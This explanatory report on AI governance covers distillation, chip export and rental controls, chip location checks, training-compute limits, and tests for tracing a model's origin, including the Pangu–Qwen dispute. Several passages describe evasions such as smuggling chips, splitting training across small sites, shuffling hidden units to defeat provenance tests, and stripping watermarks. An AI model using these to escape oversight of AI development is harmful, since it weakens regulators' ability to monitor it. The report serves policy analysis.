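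That last step is a mistake for the kind of distillation these companies allegedly practise. The student model has its own weights, and often a different size and design. Someone who steals weights immediately gets everything the model can do, whereas an imitator gets an uneven approximation and has to pay for training. Even perfect security for the original weights would not prevent this imitation. These are good reasons to call distillation rebuilding. Another is that ordinary developers legally distil their own models every day.

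Whether distillation is closer to copying or rebuilding depends on the case. When DeepSeek fine-tuned small existing models on R1's reasoning, most of the improvement came from R1, so the result was fairly close to a copy of one skill. Kimi K3 is a huge model that needed a great deal of training whatever Moonshot took from Claude, so it looks more like a rebuilt model with some copied parts.

For a government choosing controls, timing matters more than whether distillation is called copying or rebuilding. While the imitator is still collecting answers, the host can disrupt the collection by checking identities, closing accounts and pursuing resellers. Once the imitator has the answers, only limits on training can slow it down. After training, the host has no more power over the student than over a model built independently, and if the imitator publishes the weights, anyone can copy the student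 directly.

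## How can independent development be detected and limited?

A developer that rebuilds a capability without using anyone else's weights or model outputs still needs chips, electricity and people who know how to train models. Governments can restrict chip sales and can often see the buildings that house the chips. Restricting knowledge is harder because researchers take it with them when they change jobs.

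### Why large training runs are hard to hide

OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and some experts think a leading training run could need millions of chips by 2030. Only a few factories can make these chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, and for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Barnett concludes that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding the ones already sold.

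Outsiders can also estimate the size of a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. It bases these estimates on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and data on chip supply. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the power available for AI there at up to 286 megawatts. They needed Huawei's own documents to judge that much of the campus is for AI. Satellite images can reveal a big data centre and its rough capacity, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers.

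Smaller runs are much easier to hide. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-managed training run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under half of what GPT-4 took, needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses about 4.5 megawatts. A run one-tenth that size needs about 320 chips and 450 kilowatts, and would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

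### Which controls exist

The table lists the main controls in roughly the order a government could apply them. The judgements about technology draw partly on *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which graded each measure's readiness in 2025.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 | Is the technology ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Export limits on chips and chipmaking tools | In force | Yes |
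| Customer checks by companies that rent out chips | In force under a US rule since November 19 | Yes, but they depend on honest records |
| Location checks on exported chips | Before Congress; NVIDIA requires them of some customers | Software versions work; tamper-proof hardware needs more research |
| A register of AI chips | Proposed | Yes for new chips, much less so for those already sold |
| A ban on training above a compute limit | Proposed | The limit is easy to define but hard to enforce |
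| International inspection of data centres | Proposed | Yes for counting chips, no for reliably checking what they run |

### Limits on chips and the machines that make them

In October 2022 and October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export controls to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, set out extra checks for companies that manufacture and package chips. These checks matter because a buyer can hide behind another company. Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips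 from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The limits have not always tightened. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell China the H200, which is one generation behind NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since stopped selling H200s in China. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would extend the limits on chipmaking tools after a period of negotiation with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan.

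Huawei can't yet make up the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as NVIDIA. A longer report by Epoch AI explains why the gap should persist. In 2028, NVIDIA should have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap roughly 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, its output would reach about 11% of NVIDIA's.

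The gap in installed chips is smaller, partly because Chinese companies also use foreign ones. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch AI's estimates that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the new chips by number, so its chips were weaker on average.

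ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* describes a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated China's total computing power as equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The study estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet found Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. It listed distillation as one of the main reasons the gap was so small. The export limits seem to have left Chinese developers short of chips without keeping them far behind, although nobody knows how close they would be with unrestricted access. Some may already be managing without American chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s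 AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

### Checks on companies that rent out chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

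"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could do almost 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, or complete a run the size of DeepSeek V3.2's in about five and a half months. A company that stayed under the limit could still train a fairly capable model, though it would have few chips left for experiments. The rule counts chips together across data centres that work as one system, but apparently not across unconnected ones.

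Data centres have to find out who their customers really are. The rule covers access through intermediaries, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it also applies if a data centre starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. This gives suppliers a good reason to ask data centres who their customers are.

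The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate renting. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists that bill among proposals still before Congress.

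Early signs suggest that the curbs on renting are having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. But the rule is only a few weeks old, and companies may find other ways to rent.

None of these controls depends on what a customer is training. A Chinese online shop needs a licence for a large enough cluster unless it uses the chips only to recommend products, but an American company doesn't need one to train a dangerous model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless it requires providers to identify their customers. Detecting a dangerous training run would also require providers to report what their largest customers were doing, whatever country those customers came from.

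### Finding out where chips go

Licences are of little use if chips can be smuggled to another country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s.

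The Chip Security Act, also cleared for the defence bill, would require exported AI chips to be able to show whether they have gone to a forbidden country. One option is a location check, or ping. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal to make the chip seem closer.

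Chipmakers have publicly doubted that this would work, but their doubts now look weak. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that they could do it. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its chip-tracking software.

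It is harder to make a check that a skilled smuggler can't fake. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could exploit the tracking feature. It compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American device that encrypted phone calls but gave the government built-in access. A researcher found a major flaw in the device.

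The bill also lets the Commerce Department choose on-site audits instead of pings. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for periodic audits, not random ones, so a smuggler could move chips back before the auditors came. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

A smuggler could disconnect a chip from the internet. The missing reply would show that something was wrong, but not where the chip was, and the chip would keep working. Barnett wants chips that stop working unless they can prove their location. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause in the act against mandatory kill switches, which rules out requiring this. The act would mainly help officials identify customers who had lost chips and stop further sales to them.

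### Limits on the size of a training run

Unlike export controls, which limit who gets chips, training-compute thresholds limit what anyone may do with them. Governments have so far used these thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not to ban training. Barnett describes a regime in which states would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and verify that other states were doing the same.

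If training runs are limited to 10²⁵ FLOP, a run one-tenth that size can match a model trained at the limit once the computing needed for a given ability has fallen tenfold. This takes ln(10)/ln(r) years if that requirement falls by a factor of r each year. The table shows this time for published values of r, the limit that would keep the original ability out of reach after three years, and the number of H100s that could complete a run of that size in 90 days.

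| Yearly fall in computing needed | When a 10²⁴ FLOP run catches up | Limit needed after three years | H100s for 90 days at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 119 |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 15 |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP | 3 |
| 60× | 7 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Less than 1 |

At the central estimate of 10×, a fixed limit would lose its tenfold margin within a year. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would affect more universities and small companies training harmless models. After three years, regulators would have to monitor anyone with three H100s.

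These figures assume progress continues at the same pace under the limit. Progress would probably slow, because much of the saving so far has come from distillation and from methods that work best in large runs. A strict limit would stop anyone from making larger models to distill, though the existing ones would still be available. A threshold could therefore last longer than the table suggests, but it would still need to be lowered regularly.

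### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare the total with sales records without any new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates periodic inspections as ready to use. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary service to customers, preferably without seeing the company's secrets. The paper rates monitoring through special chip hardware as far from ready, and says software monitoring may be easier to evade.

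Barnett suggests that if states didn't trust the monitoring, they could turn the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would be fairly convincing, but nobody could then run existing models on those chips either. Another option is to stop making AI chips, since it is easier to verify that a factory has shut down than to find out what a chip is calculating.

Governments would be most reluctant to open their military data centres, where rivals would most suspect a secret project. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. No such agreement exists for AI. Until one does, states can check satellite images, electricity use and supply records for signs of large undeclared sites, but these methods would probably miss a site with a few hundred chips.

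### Ways around the limits

Smuggling undermines a ban on large training runs more than it undermines export limits, because the ban works only if nearly every large cluster is visible. Export limits can still slow a country down if some chips get through. An estimated 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If each was roughly as fast as an H100, they equal only about 3% of China's present computing power, but together in one place they could complete more than 40 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

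Untracked computing power could also grow while its share of the total stays the same. The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If 1% of it always escaped tracking, the untracked amount would double every seven months too at that rate.

A developer might also spread one training run across several sites, each too small to attract attention. Chips usually exchange data constantly during training, so developers keep them close together. But researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, and Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing such methods. Regulators could limit the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic between clusters. These measures would intrude on more people,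 and a capable developer might still get around the traffic checks.

A training limit also doesn't count the computing used for inference, so a developer could train a model below the limit and then get better results from it by giving it more computing time for each task. If dangerous results needed a very large cluster, inspectors would already be watching the site, but they would have to check the model's use as well as its training.

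### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Someone with enough chips still has to know how to train a good model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how companies might protect this knowledge. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights, such as better model designs, methods for training a finished model further, and ways to run it more cheaply.

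A company can keep weights in a few closely guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain in a conversation. The experts said that someone could have leaked the idea behind the transformer in an overheard phone call or at a party. Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to prevent such leaks. Even at 400 KB an hour, the tightest of RAND's example limits, a 3 KB page of notes would get out in under half a minute.

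Six of the 44 methods are new to this report, including getting an employee to talk, learning from former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Experts judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, because these methods rely on mistakes such as exposed passwords.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights. At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, screening of new staff and a ban on research on personal devices. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts staff's international travel and reviews their social media posts. At level 5, researchers work only in isolated buildings, possibly with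 living quarters on site, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most secret compartments.

These measures would slow the research they protect, since a new model combines ideas from many teams. The experts generally agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones are justified. Experts from intelligence work mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth it. Keeping teams' work separate also gets harder when staff use AI assistants, because an assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another.

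Secrecy can't protect an idea that customers can see in the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example. Once one company had shown that a model could improve by working through a problem at length, others knew what to try. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so guarding weights also helps protect those methods.

### What a leak of methods is worth

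Stealing a training method can help a thief for longer than stealing a model, which is useful immediately but soon goes out of date. The thief can't run the method itself, but can use it to improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had learned this method before it was published could have made each new model they trained much more useful.

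Suppose such a leak gave a rival all of a company's secret methods, and these were a year ahead of everyone else's. If algorithmic progress reduces the necessary computing by 3× a year, the rate RAND uses, the rival could match the company's model with about a third of the computing, which would cut a $500 million computing bill to $167 million. At 10× a year, it would need about a tenth, or $50 million. Few leaks would reveal everything, and others might discover the same ideas within weeks.

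A rival that stole a developer's methods would still need chips, data and good engineers. Stolen methods are therefore most valuable to other large developers and to states. A criminal gang with 16 GPUs would gain much more from stolen weights, though it could sell the methods to someone with more chips. A leak of methods would also weaken a training-compute threshold, because more developers could reach a dangerous ability while staying below it.

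### Staff moves and prosecutions

Researchers who move to a rival still know what worked at their old company. That company can remove their access, hold an exit interview and remind them of their duty of confidentiality, but it can't stop them from using their general skill. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are, also doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

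Prosecutors can charge people who take documents. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Ding had uploaded files containing the secrets to a personal account over about a year, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The case may deter others, but it came long after Ding took the files. The uploads also gave investigators evidence that they wouldn't have against someone who only remembered an idea.

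### Proposals to restrict research

Protecting secrets doesn't stop other people from making the same discoveries. Barnett argues that governments would probably also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient if they wanted a training limit to last more than a few months. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests banning specific kinds of research, tracking key researchers' locations and employers, and monitoring their computers. It also suggests that developers train their models to refuse to help with this research.

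The paper rates tracking researchers as technically ready, but it rates defining and banning the dangerous research as less ready, which is a serious weakness. A method that makes training cheaper also helps a hospital or university train a harmless model. Barnett would restrict work that improves general ability but not narrow applications, yet many useful techniques contribute to both. In the United States, such a ban would also face constitutional challenges.

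Barnett suggests enforcing the restrictions through regular interviews with researchers. Few people can currently advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret project. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and inspectors might not be able to enter a classified laboratory.

Interviews would also miss research done by AI systems. Companies are already racing to automate their AI research, and if AI systems do most of a project's work, a government can't judge its research capacity by counting human staff. The government would then have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters.

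## Can investigators tell afterwards where a model came from?

A law that treats a copied model differently from a rebuilt one works only if investigators can tell the two apart. They would want to know whether a suspect model has the same weights as another model, whether someone made it by training the other model's weights further, or whether its developer trained it on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. Investigators can usually answer the first two questions if they can get both models' weights, but they have no equally reliable test for distillation.

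### Comparing two sets of weights

A computer can confirm in minutes that two files are identical. But a thief can change the file without changing how the model behaves. The processing units inside a neural network, called hidden units, have no natural order, so the thief can shuffle them, along with their connections. The file will look quite different, but the model will give the same answers. Further training also changes the weights.

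Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this lack of order to test whether two models are related. A developer sets a new model's weights at random before training, so each hidden unit is equally likely to be in any position. If two models were trained separately, the tenth unit in one is no more likely to resemble the tenth unit in the other than the five-hundredth. If one model descends from the other, the units still line up, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts them without moving them. The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the hidden units of one model and measures again. If the models were trained separately, the chance that the original order would give a higher similarity than all of 99 shuffles is 1 in 100. A faster version of the test can give far smaller probabilities.

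The researchers tried this test on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the models had received 750 billion tokens of extra training, more than a third of what Meta used to train Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly did not flag them as related.

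A thief who shuffles the units after fine-tuning can fool this version. Zhu and colleagues designed another, which matches the units of the two models before comparing them. It still caught every related pair, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so an investigator who set the threshold at 0.01 should wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated pairs as related. Unlike the first version, this one has no mathematical guarantee.

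Other methods are less dependable. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) found that a method that compares models' internal activity gave a similarity above 0.8 for early layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, even though the two models are unrelated. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) looks for traces of a model's random starting point and reports that the raw scores of related and unrelated models overlap. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing methods fail in many cases where an investigator needs to tell one model family from another.

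Even a good test can't establish who copied or leaked a model. Zhu and colleagues' test can show that two models are related, but not whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the model whose leak Mistral's head acknowledged in 2024, is related to Meta's Llama 2-70B. Meta had published Llama 2, so this match wasn't evidence of theft, and it doesn't identify who leaked Mistral's version.

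### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The best-known public dispute over a model's origin concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model from Huawei. Huawei published the model on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group suspected upcycling, in which a developer copies a smaller model's weights into a larger design and continues training.

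Qwen's weights were already public, so nobody needed to steal them. The question was whether Huawei had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips, as it said. If it had, Pangu was evidence that a Chinese company could develop a large model without NVIDIA chips.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of four sets of weights in each layer that control how the model relates words to one another. This gave four sequences for each model, with one number per layer. They then measured how closely the sequences for two models rose and fell together. The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

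Critics also found a copyright notice from the Qwen team in the code Huawei had released, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Huawei also said it had made important innovations in the design. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had properly licensed and marked all of it. Someone later deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, though copies survive.

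The copyright notice is weak evidence, because a developer can reuse another team's code and still train its own weights. The correlation is stronger evidence but isn't conclusive. Each sequence contains only a few dozen numbers, and a dozen models is a small sample for judging how often unrelated models look alike. The paper also contains careless errors, such as giving Pangu's claimed training total as 13 trillion tokens on one page and 15 trillion on another.

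Zhang published a much stronger test the following month. The two models had 101,486 tokens in common, and each model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Zhang looked for a single reordering of those lists that would make Pangu's representations line up with Qwen's. If the models were unrelated, the probability of a match at least this good would be roughly:

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here c is a score for the match and n is the length of each list. The factor n! is needed because the test picks the best of all possible orderings. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which makes p less than 1 in 10 to the power of 3,000,000. Zhang warns that rounding errors could make the true probability much larger. But the threshold for declaring a match was 2 × 10⁻²³, far above the calculated p, and other parts of the two models also matched.

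The calculation would give the same result if Qwen had come from Pangu, so other evidence has to show which model was derived from the other. Pangu appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B, and Zhang concludes that it reuses Qwen's weights, which is by far the most likely explanation. A common ancestor could also produce the match, but then Huawei still wouldn't have trained Pangu from scratch. Huawei could rebut Zhang's conclusion by letting outsiders examine saved copies of Pangu from the first days of training, when a model built from scratch would still be close to random. If Zhang is right, Pangu is much weaker evidence than Huawei claimed of what its chips can do without someone else's model to start from.

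### When only the answers are available

Someone who has stolen or copied a model can keep the weights hidden and offer only a hosted service. *AdaptPrint* (2026) calls this the black-box setting, in which an investigator can send questions and read the replies but can't look inside the model.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They send the suspect model and its alleged parent the same short random prompts and measure how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, they measure the suspect's agreement with several of those for comparison. If the suspect matched its alleged parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and no unrelated model on more than 30%, a gap that large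 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

On two collections totalling more than 600 models, the test was right 90% to 95% of the time when it identified a model as derived from another, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. That is accurate enough to justify an investigation, but a court or a government imposing sanctions should want stronger evidence. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, and they expect heavy retraining to make it less sensitive.

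The choice of output test matters greatly. Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler comparison of models' next-token probabilities and found it unreliable. By that measure, the original Llama was more similar to Llama 2 than CodeLlama was, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 and Meta trained the original Llama separately.

Newer methods use more of the information an investigator is likely to have. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but it uses the original model's token probabilities, which that model's owner can easily supply. It also assumes that the suspect model's host doesn't filter or alter replies to the test questions. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of likely parents instead of one name. If an investigator sets the confidence level at 95%, the list should contain every true parent among the candidates at least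 95% of the time. The method can't identify a parent that isn't among the candidates.

A model's style also changes with the conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model taking over a conversation from another model starts to write like its predecessor. When DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's score for detecting the switch fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Some tests calibrated on fresh conversations flagged correctly labelled models in long ones, in the worst case every time. Tian recommends comparing the suspect model's replies with the claimed model's replies to the same conversation.

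### Marks that developers plant

A developer can make identification easier by planting a mark in advance. One method is to train the model on pairs of random strings, so that it answers the first string in a pair with the second. Other models should not give that reply, so a suspect model that does probably contains the original weights. Zhang reports that a similar test exposed Llama3-V as a copy of another model, MiniCPM. The prompts were rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, and the expected answers were the modern characters.

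Investigators can check for a planted mark through a hosted service, but the developer has to plant it in advance and keep the prompts that reveal it secret. Yoon and colleagues argue that planted marks often don't survive lengthy further training.

A watermark marks the text instead of the model. For each token, the host uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary and makes the model slightly favour one part. If the favoured part is half the vocabulary, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 500 favoured tokens. A text with 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, which is extremely unlikely by chance. Rewriting the text with another model can remove the pattern, though. This kind of watermark is also unreliable for open-weight models, because users run the model themselves and can leave out the step that adds it.

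Watermarks could help detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues cite research which found that a student model can pick up a watermark from the text it learns from, but that further fine-tuning can remove it. A distiller would probably do some further fine-tuning anyway.

### Why distillation is harder to prove

A weight test can't detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models trained from separate random starting weights as independent, even if one learned from the other's answers, because the student never contained the teacher's weights. Zhang's test found no link between the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, but this doesn't show whether either company trained its model on another model's outputs.

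Investigators are left with similarities in what the models write, which often have innocent explanations. As in the dispute over Kimi K3, a model may have picked up Claude's habits from answers that other people posted on the web. Models may also resemble each other because their developers used the same public datasets.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 40% of models that have only seen Claude's answers on the web do too. An investigator who thought distillation as likely as not should raise the probability to two-thirds after seeing a model make this slip. The slip can't prove much as long as web text can also cause it.

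Account records can prove more, because a host's logs contain information that the finished student does not: when each request arrived, what it contained, which version of the model answered and how the customer paid. Anthropic, for example, used its logs to connect some requests with particular Moonshot employees, which no analysis of Kimi K3's writing could do. An imitator also cannot erase the logs by training the student further.

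Logs still can't show that anyone trained a model on the answers, and outsiders usually have to rely on the host's account of what the logs contain. An independent auditor could check the logs without publishing customers' conversations, which would make such accusations much easier to trust.

To show what happened after collection, an investigator would need the imitator's training data or an insider's testimony. The next best evidence might be a planted mark, meaning a few distinctive answers that a host gives to one suspected group of accounts and to no other customer. If a new model later reproduced those answers, its developer could not easily claim that they came from the open web, though it might have bought them from a reseller.

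### What would count as proof

| Claim | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are the same | Both files | Who took them and how |
| Someone trained the weights further | A statistical test on both files | Which model came first, or whether both share a parent |
| The developer trained on another model's answers | The host's logs together with the developer's training data | How much the answers improved the model |
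| The development was independent | Full training records and early saved copies of the model | Whether the developer used stolen methods or left something out |

How much evidence is needed depends on the action it has to justify. A host can close an account for breaking its access rules, but a government should have more than a resemblance between two models before it freezes a company's property for distillation. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a wrong match can lead to a lawsuit or force a developer to retrain a model, while a missed match leaves a problematic model in use.

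Independent development is the hardest claim to prove, because a developer has to show what it didn't use. A weight test that finds no match is some evidence against copying but can't rule out distillation. Training records would help, but they contain the methods that companies most want to keep secret, and a dishonest developer could leave out the data it shouldn't have had. A rule requiring every developer to prove its independence would therefore burden honest companies and be fairly easy for dishonest ones to evade.

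## What do laws control today?

Current laws on advanced AI mostly depend on facts such as how much computing the training took, how much revenue the developer has, or what citizenship a user holds, rather than on whether a developer copied a model or rebuilt it, which is harder to establish. Some apply to the weights or to access to a hosted model, and others apply to people who modify models or train new ones. The United States had an export control written specifically for weights, but never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026.

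### The export control on weights

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of items that companies may need a licence to send abroad, each with its own control number. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added number 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

*The Commerce Control List*, on eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, contains the text of the control. It covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including both pre-training and fine-tuning. A company needed a licence to send those weights to any country, with some exceptions. Under the entry's counting method, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a model with a trillion weights would reach the limit after roughly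 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

4E091 exempted published weights, and it went easy on models derived from them. Someone who modified an open-weight model could keep the new weights private and still export them freely, unless the extra training came to more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that would allow another 5 × 10²⁵. (This takes the 25% as a share of the original training. If it means a share of the finished model's total, the allowance is about 6.7 × 10²⁵.)

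The entry also covered distillation, which few other AI rules do. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a student model with 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on answers from a closed teacher model that had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The student would count as having used more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and exporting its weights would require a licence.

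This control would have stopped an American company from exporting a small distilled version of a large closed model as if it were an ordinary small model. It would have done much less about the distillation campaigns that American companies allege. Even the largest campaign whose size has been published probably yielded too little text to make up 10% of a big training run, unless the imitator trained on the answers many times. The imitator could also have escaped the control by publishing the weights of its distilled model.

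A further exemption wrote a form of marginal risk into law by covering closed models no better than the best open-weight model. Officials would work out how many operations a developer needed to match that open-weight model using the most efficient published methods, and any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. Better algorithms were not supposed to lower this threshold, but better open-weight models could raise it, which would have loosened the control on closed models.

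### When the control ended

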